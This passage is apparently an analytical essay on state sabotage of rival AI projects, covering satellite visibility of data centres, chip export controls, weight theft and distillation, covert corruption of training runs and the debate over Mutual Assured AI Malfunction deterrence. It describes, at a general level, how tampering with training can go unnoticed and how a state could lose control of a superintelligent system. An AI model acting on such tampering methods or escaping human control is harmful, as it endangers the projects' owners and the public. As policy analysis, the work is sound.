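Gigawatt data centres are hard to hide because their chips need huge cooling systems, which satellites can photograph. Epoch uses these images and building permits to estimate a site's capacity, and thinks about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An attacker is therefore unlikely to overlook a data centre of this size the way the planners of the 1991 air campaign overlooked Iraqi nuclear sites. Smaller sites, which together use a lot of power, are easier to miss.

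However, a satellite image does not reveal what the chips are doing. A site may run many jobs at once for different users, so the country's most important training run may share a building with a customer-service chatbot. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says that outsiders can probably see much of today's AI projects, because the most advanced training needs many thousands of specialised chips, but warns that this could change. If developers learned to train equally good models with fewer chips, or to spread a run over many small sites, an AI project would resemble Iraq's hidden programme of the 1980s more than Osirak.

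Rebuilding a large AI data centre from scratch takes about as long as rebuilding a reactor. At the sites Epoch tracked in 2025, reaching one gigawatt took, or was due to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction. The CIA thought France could rebuild Osirak in one to three years. Iraq had only one such reactor, but a large AI company can move work to another site while it rebuilds.

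If the building survives, the repair could be quicker. Epoch AI's default assumption is that a new building starts operating 150 days after the roof is finished, which allows for installing the equipment and connecting the network. That assumes power, cooling and chips are available, and the chips are the expensive part. Epoch puts the typical cost of a site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Most of Amazon's services in the Gulf were still disrupted six months after the first drones hit, which suggests that repairs in a war zone can take much longer than fitting out a new building in peacetime.

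### Suppliers and chip makers

Chip production is closer to the kind of bottleneck that heavy water from Vemork, in Norway, was for Germany. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A company that loses a data centre can buy or rent existing chips, but if chip production stopped, every developer would eventually run short, including those in the country responsible. Germany's enemies did not need the Norwegian heavy water, whereas rival AI powers largely depend on the same chip supply chain.

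Nobody knows how long a serious loss of chip production would last. Barnett and Scher list the time a country would need to make its own AI chips among their open research questions. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how the wait for more computing power has grown even without an attack. Developers once only had to rent a little computing power, but by the 2020s they were ordering tens of thousands of chips, with lengthy negotiations and deliveries. Further growth requires new data centres and new chip factories.

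Governments can also withhold chips, which has had the clearest effect of any method so far. In November 2026 the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the United States had tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, many of which had been using data centres elsewhere in Asia. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, had allegedly postponed releases as a result. Epoch estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia built with Chinese chips has just 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee. Such a restriction affects every Chinese developer at once and damages nothing, much as France held Iraq back by refusing to replace Osirak on the old terms. China's response also resembles earlier cases. DeepSeek, another leading developer, is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, which would make it harder to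 hold back this way again.

### Researchers, methods and weights

Iran's bomb designers were a small group with one employer. AI researchers work for several competing companies that constantly hire from one another, so knowledge of how to train a good model is much more widespread. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited several researchers from OpenAI with very large pay offers. OpenAI still released GPT-5 that August and an improved version in December. This is only weak evidence that researchers are replaceable, because OpenAI kept most of its staff. But Meta's hiring suggests that, as with the German engineers in Egypt, a rival who wants to deprive a project of its people may do better to offer them jobs than to attack them.

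Methods have spread between countries too. DW reports that China's lag behind the United States in advanced AI has shrunk from as much as five years to a few months. In July 2026 a benchmarking firm ranked Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, third in the world, though newer models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September (The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026)). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic most of its revenue. Chinese developers reached this standard through some mixture of their own research, published work and copying, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

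The weights are even easier to copy. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers, and Meta could not get them back. Unlike a stolen bomb blueprint, weights are ready to use, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

Stolen weights go out of date. A thief who has the model but not the methods behind it can use and adjust it, but may struggle to build its successor, as the Soviet bloc did after copying IBM's computers. The best model changes every few months, so a single theft might be worth less than a steady source inside the company.

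### A month's delay and a four-month lead

Suppose an AI project has four months of work left when an attack disables half its compute for two months. By the delay rule, the project finishes one month late (½ × 2). If a rival is four months behind and keeps its pace, the lead shrinks from four months to three.

To eliminate the lead, the attack would have to do much more. If the project lost half its compute and never replaced it, the remaining four months of work would take eight, and the rival would catch up. But a large company would probably replace the compute lost by a priority project. Suppose it uses 40% of its chips for this training run and 60% to serve customers, and the attack destroys half of the chips in the training run. The company could restore the run to full strength by moving a third of the customer chips to it, provided those chips were suitable and well enough connected.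 The project would hardly be delayed, though customers would face slower service or higher prices.

The figure of four months is Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models on average between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model and measured the time since the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. The average rises to six months if an open model counts as having caught up only when it scores higher than the closed model, rather than when the two are merely hard to tell apart statistically.

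This only roughly approximates a rival state's lag, because some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed. Most other estimates are longer. Two of those below come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI models.

| Who made the estimate | What it compares with the best models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open models, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
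| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open model at cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese models, November 2026 | Could grow to 9 months |

How far a model appears to trail its rivals depends on the test. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which included unpublished tests that developers could not have prepared for, found V4 to be on a par with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 scored 97% on a public mathematics test, against 100% for GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, but 44% against 78% on CAISI's unpublished programming test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that public tests understate the gap, by almost a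 factor of two. A general score can also hide weakness in the skill that matters most to a rival. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates Kimi K3 well below the newest leading models at cyber tasks.

Epoch points out that companies do not always release their best models, which would make the true gap even longer. A project close to a major advance might be one its owner is keeping secret.

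The lag also measures only how long ago the leaders reached the follower's present level. The follower might need more or less time than that to reach the leaders' present level. The two sides' progress is also connected. If the follower learns from the leader's published models, an attack that delays the leader's next model by a month may also delay the follower's, and the lead would then shrink by less than a month. But if the leader's project would have produced an AI that speeds up further research, a month's delay could matter much more than it appears to.

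By every estimate in the table, a one-month delay would leave the leader ahead, but a theft could close the whole gap in a day. If the open-model figure is about right, though, anyone can already download a model four months behind the best, so the thief would gain less than Moscow did from its atomic spies.

### What thieves have taken

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023 he had copied thousands of pages of confidential material about the chips and software that Google uses to train its models, while secretly working with two technology companies in China. A recipient would still have needed chips, money and engineers to use the stolen methods and designs. It is uncertain how much time they could have saved anyone, as it is for most of what Line X collected.

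A developer can also copy a model's capabilities without access to the company's files, by training its own model on the better model's answers. This is called distillation. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of using it to extract capabilities from leading American models, and called their activities aggressive and malicious, according to The Korea Times. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, Tom's Hardware reports. Companies also routinely distil their own models, so whether a case counts as theft depends on whose model was used and on what terms.

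Distillation passes on some of a model's skills without its weights, so the copy usually stays behind the original. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six, which assumes that such defences and the chip restrictions both work. If the estimate is right, access to American chips and American models' answers had together kept Chinese developers three to six months closer to their American rivals. But this is a technology news site's forecast, and Chinese developers will probably find partial substitutes for both the chips and the answers.

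All of this speeds up the follower without damaging the leader's work, as did the Soviet collection that the Farewell documents exposed. The leader loses time only through its own precautions. Strict limits on who may see the weights or discuss a method can slow research, and hiding more of a model's reasoning to hinder copying also hides it from honest customers.

### Corrupted training

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training on a research project. According to rumours in China, the incident had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called the rumours greatly exaggerated and said its commercial models were unaffected. It then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

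If the accusation is true, one junior staff member held up colleagues' work without government help. The case gives little indication of how long such interference could delay a major project, because ByteDance had an interest in playing down the damage and the sum it claimed in court may not match the time its researchers lost.

The delay from corrupted training depends mainly on how long the corruption goes unnoticed. Suppose engineers save a model once a week. If a power cut stops the run in week nine, they lose less than a week's work. If somebody corrupted the run in week three and they find out in week nine, they have to go back six weeks. If they can't tell when the corruption began, they may start again and lose all nine weeks, and they will want to check other models that the same people or machines worked on.

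The nearest state precedent, fast16, apparently went on for years, but it is an uncertain guide to how well the same idea would work against AI. Bomb designers could have exposed it by repeating a calculation on a separate system. Training a model has no single correct result to check against, which helps a saboteur. But training tolerates small errors, and AI companies test their models constantly, whereas a secret bomb programme could rarely test anything. An error large enough to set a model back by months would probably show up in those tests, though they might not reveal its cause. The effect of fast16 itself is unknown, so it cannot be used to estimate how long such sabotage would delay an AI project.

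### The H20 dispute

Distrust of hardware can hold a project back even if nobody has tampered with the hardware. In 2025 China's government publicly raised concerns about the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The US government had stopped its sale in April and had agreed in July to allow it again. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips contained hidden functions that would let outsiders locate them or shut them down. Nvidia said they did not, and the regulator published no evidence that they did, but Chinese officials went on to discourage companies from buying the H20.

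China had some grounds for asking. American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips should be able to report their location, and Hendrycks and colleagues had recommended the same that March to catch smugglers. A buyer who knows that the seller's government wants one hidden function in a chip may well suspect that it contains others.

The H20 is an uncertain example of the kind of distrust Gus Weiss had hoped for from the KGB. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security warning about Nvidia served that purpose whether or not officials believed it. The developers do not seem to have been very worried. More than a year later, according to Tom's Hardware, they still wanted Nvidia's chips most, and many had been renting them in other Asian countries. Renting gave them less chance to inspect the hardware than buying would have.

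## Would the threat of sabotage deter a race to advanced AI?

The threat of an attack might slow an AI project even if no one carries out the attack, just as suspicion of a chip can slow its buyer. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy on that possibility and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied data for training models.

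### The proposal

Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that alone had it might develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear forces. If that state lost control of the system, everybody would be in danger. They argue that either prospect would lead rivals to sabotage any project that seemed likely to build superintelligence first, and that a government expecting this would not try to build it first. They present MAIM both as a description of the current situation and as advice to maintain it.

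The means of attack escalate from spying to covert tampering, then to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert tampering to Stuxnet and call physical attacks on data centres "likely unnecessary". To keep escalation from leading to war, they want states to explain in advance what would provoke them, build data centres in remote places, and reach understandings not to harden those centres against sabotage.

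The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being struck first. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) lists seven features that made MAD effective, including an unmistakable trigger, a known attacker and a near-certain counterstrike. It judges that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that this is the wrong test, because MAD threatens retaliation after an attack while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is finished. On this view, MAIM needs neither a surviving arsenal nor proof of who attacked.

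A larger difference between MAD and MAIM is that MAIM makes striking first the policy. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest the American effort to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme as a closer parallel. They wrote between the bombing campaigns of 2025 and 2026, so the threat had already failed to deter Iran.

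### Threats and attacks

Deterrence succeeds when nobody has to carry out the threat, but most of the precedents are attacks that took place. They show how much damage a target should expect, which is only one factor in whether it gives in.

A few cases come closer to a pure threat. In 1969, Soviet hints of an attack helped bring China into negotiations but did not limit its arsenal. Six states were considered as targets but never attacked, and all six went on to build nuclear weapons. However, some of them may not have known of the plans, and the list would leave out any state that a threat deterred from starting a programme.

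Stuxnet is an odd model for a deterrent because it depended on Iran not knowing about it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter a government even if that government couldn't identify the saboteur. This is plausible for a government deciding whether to start a project, but one whose training runs keep failing for no clear reason does not know what it is meant to stop doing.

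For the threat to work, five things have to be true:

1. Rivals regard a bid for AI dominance as intolerable.
2. They can see it coming in time.
3. They can disrupt it repeatedly.
4. They can credibly threaten to do so without starting a wider war.
5. The target would rather hold back than hide or fortify its project.

Barnett and Scher set similar conditions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*: clear red lines, monitoring that can detect violations, and the ability and will to respond.

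### Would rivals find an AI lead intolerable?

Israel found the prospect of an Iraqi bomb intolerable. Menachem Begin overruled senior colleagues and ordered the bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, although it was a poor source of plutonium. The United States feared a Chinese bomb, but in 1964 chose to let China test one.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI would give one state dominance. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States, could probably steal the weights it lacked, and could protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep a deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon develops the nuclear argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Fearon argues that a disarming first strike would be enormously complex and impossible to test beforehand, and that the defender could respond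 with decoys, random movements and communications cut off from outside networks. A state therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, however good its AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead might not stay small. They expect the danger to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research to build their successors. A state that started this a few months before its rivals could end up far ahead of them. This answers the point about six months well, but it answers Fearon less well, because his argument holds even if the gap is large.

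Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, argues in the same volume that what leaders believe may matter more than who is right. Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to expect a sudden defeat. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to let the Americans go first and learn from them, in which case sabotaging American projects would damage its own source of ideas.

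These attitudes could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that fears of a first strike, even if unfounded, could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

### Could they see it coming?

Israel discovered Syria's secret reactor at al-Kibar before it started up, but the CIA still saw no weapons programme in Iraq nearly two years after one had begun.

Large data centres are easy to find, but outsiders can't see what the chips inside are doing. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem", in which a project advances in steps so small that no single one seems to justify an attack. Barnett and Scher raise the same concern about red lines.

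Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line, which is a huge fleet of AIs developing the next generation with no human involvement. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the power grid.

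The grid is an imperfect comparison, because an attack on it would happen on a particular day and everyone would notice, whereas the automation of research is gradual. Rendall and colleagues write that its early stages have arguably arrived, since AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. A rival would have to decide how much automation was too much, then establish that the other side had reached that level. Inspectors could measure the quantity and enrichment of Iran's uranium, yet governments still disagreed about how close Iran was to a bomb and when force was justified.

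The time available for a response is also uncertain. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections run from months to years. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that sufficiently slow progress has a drawback too, because the leader may never get far enough ahead to frighten anybody.

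Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, and Mazarr repeats their warning of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja agree about the danger but say it comes from any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Their reply is incomplete. Rivals would watch each other anxiously in any case, but a doctrine that approves of attacks on unfinished projects makes each misreading more dangerous.

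More openness would help on either view. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND volume, argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before very capable AI arrives. She wants governments and companies to reveal information such as test results and the scale of their computing, so that others can follow their progress, without publishing the models. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections of data centres and ways to verify where chips are.

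### Could they disrupt it again and again?

The Allies attacked the heavy water plant at Vemork until Germany gave up production there, and this is the best case for repeated sabotage. The best case against it is Natanz, where output kept rising despite Stuxnet.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more exposed than that. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all this would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on research.

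Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat is credible on this scale. As Mazarr summarises their argument, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit hundreds if one company led the race from a few sites. But after such an attack, a government with several strong companies could shift its support to another.

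Delaney counts sabotage as effective only if it delays American AI by at least six months. By the delay rule, that would mean putting half of a project's compute out of action for a year, or all of it for six months. Stuxnet caused no disruption on that scale. The explosions at La Seyne-sur-Mer in 1979 and Natanz in 2020 may have caused delays that long, and Iran's drones disrupted Amazon's Gulf services for more than six months.

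Those attacks were all physical. No computer attack on a strategic programme has clearly caused a delay of that length, though the effect of fast16 is unknown. The hope that physical strikes will be unnecessary therefore depends on tampering working much better against AI than it did against centrifuges.

Stealing a rival's model weights could work faster than sabotage. A comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article defending MAIM suggests that such theft is arguably a form of MAIM, because it narrows the gap between the two sides. A leader that expected to lose its weights would also have less to gain by racing. But theft gives a second government a dangerous system, which does not reduce the risk that somebody loses control of it.

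### Would they dare?

Israel bombed al-Kibar without provoking a war, but in 1994 the damage a war was likely to do was a reason for the United States not to strike Yongbyon. A Chinese attack on American data centres, or an American attack on Chinese ones, would carry risks more like those of striking Yongbyon, since both countries have nuclear weapons and other ways to retaliate.

Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American warning to show that vague threats deter. If such warnings deter attacks on the power grid, they should also make China hesitate to attack a data centre.

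An attacker could try to stay below the threshold for retaliation. Mueller thinks such a threshold certainly exists, although nobody can be sure where it is. He also observes that attacks small enough to conceal may have limited effects. A saboteur who wanted to delay a programme for long would therefore probably have to risk starting a war.

MAIM's defenders answer that states should escalate gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that early, limited attacks would show the other side that it had crossed a line and that worse could follow. Limited force did not have that effect on Iran, where strikes in 2025 were followed by a much larger war in 2026. Iran did not have nuclear weapons, so its attackers took a smaller risk than China or the United States would take in attacking each other.

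The critics also doubt that governments would see such attacks as legitimate. Wildeford and Delaney write that training a model is normal business today, while firing missiles at a data centre is not. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that norms will change as governments grasp the danger. MAD, they argue, would also have sounded absurd in 1930. The law might change more slowly than the norms. Mueller notes that striking just before an enemy attacks may be legal, but that a preventive war usually is not.

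Some American proposals aim instead to deter the saboteur. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) asks the United States to commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. It recommends a detailed, largely classified plan for officials and a deliberately less specific public statement. Mueller warns that threatening to damage the attacker's AI industry in return may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to both sides' industries. The threatened punishment would then have to extend beyond AI, which would make escalation more likely.

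### Would the target hold back?

North Korea held back on plutonium after the 1994 crisis, though not on enrichment, but the United States had offered it a deal as well as preparing for a strike. Iraq had no such offer after the strike on its Osirak reactor, nor did Iran after the 2020 explosion at Natanz. Iraq hid its nuclear programme, and Iran began building a new facility inside a mountain.

Rehman and colleagues explain why the threat of sabotage alone may not deter a state. If the state halts its project, it loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope to escape it. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how reliable the sabotage would have to be for the threat to work.

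Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a state, that the project costs 10, and that the state gets nothing by holding back. If sabotage succeeds half the time, racing is still worth 0.5 × 100 − 10, or 40. Holding back is the better choice only if sabotage succeeds more than 90% of the time. If holding back instead gives the state a share of slower, joint progress, and that share is worth 20, the threshold falls to 70%.

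In general, let *V* be the value of winning, *C* the cost of the project and *S* the value of holding back. Sabotage deters when its chance of success is greater than:

**1 − (C + S) ÷ V**

This result is a problem for MAIM because the argument that rivals would find dominance intolerable implies a very large *V*, and the larger *V* is, the closer to certain the sabotage must be. The threat is therefore weakest when the prize is most valuable, unless the saboteur adds some further punishment or offers something in return for restraint. Delaney thinks an offer is likely, since a China frightened enough to attack would probably also agree to slow its own AI if the United States did the same.

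A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds a second reason why fear may not restrain anyone. In a nuclear standoff, let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage if it does not, and *I* the cost of attempting it. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than:

**(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π**

The worse a nuclear war would be, the less attractive it is to start one. With *I* at 10 and π at one half, the prize has to exceed 120 when *D* is 100, and 1,020 when *D* is 1,000. In the model's AI race, *D* does not affect the decision. Waiting does not make a catastrophe any less likely, because a rival may cause one, so even a terrible risk gives a state no reason to wait. MAIM is an attempt to penalise racing through the threat of sabotage.

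Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. If it fortified its data centres and refused inspections, its rivals would know what it intended and could plan for it.

Hardening is a poor guide to intentions, though, because companies also have to protect themselves against thieves and criminals. Delaney says that a supporter of MAIM should want, among other things, American laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that foreign governments can see what they are doing. Few companies are likely to leave themselves exposed to China, and criminals might exploit the same weaknesses. Mueller adds that it would be hard to make the American AI industry vulnerable on purpose, since it is large and belongs to many private firms.

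The threat of sabotage might also make the target speed up. Mazarr notes that whichever side reached superintelligence before being attacked could then stop the other from attacking. A government that believed this would see each threat as a reason to finish sooner.

### One estimate of the odds

Delaney reduces the argument to three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months. If it did so, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three steps hold.

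The figures are one researcher's judgement, and his second step assumes that China carries out its attacks. Most of the 25% is therefore the chance that China attacks and the United States then holds back, rather than the chance that the threat alone deters it. Delaney allows that the United States might decide not to race if it foresaw this. The record of sabotage gives little reason to put the chance of deterrence without attacks above his figure.

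### Promises not to attack

Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with a formal commitment by the United States and China not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, which Washington would make official doctrine. He accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he combines the pledge with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. AI companies would spread out, duplicate and protect their facilities, the reverse of what MAIM recommends. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, because a rival has less reason to launch an attack that would achieve little.

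The closest existing model for a pledge not to attack data centres is the agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear sites. A data centre pledge would be harder to police. Governments would have to decide which of thousands of commercial sites it covered, and a victim might not be able to prove that a failed training run was sabotage. Mueller thinks better ways of tracing attacks are clearly desirable whichever strategy a government chooses.

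Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would not agree to halt development unless they could detect and stop violations. In their view, the ability to sabotage would make a later treaty enforceable, and a promise not to attack would give up that ability too early. Mazarr sees less need for enforcement because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment gives one side control. If he is wrong, his pledge not to attack would come under the greatest strain when it mattered most, because a government that feared for its survival might well break it.

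*Against Racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, takes a position between these two. It favours deterrence over racing but warns that deterrence could itself be unstable.

Another approach is to reduce the fear behind the race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could lower the risk of preventive war by convincing rivals that it would not dominate them even if it had AI that made this easy. The paper presents this as an option worth weighing against others, not necessarily the best one. Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind a state no one could resist. He raises the possibility of building the promise into the AI, so that it would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block any attempt to create a successor without the same rule. He doubts that Washington would agree to constrain itself that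 much.
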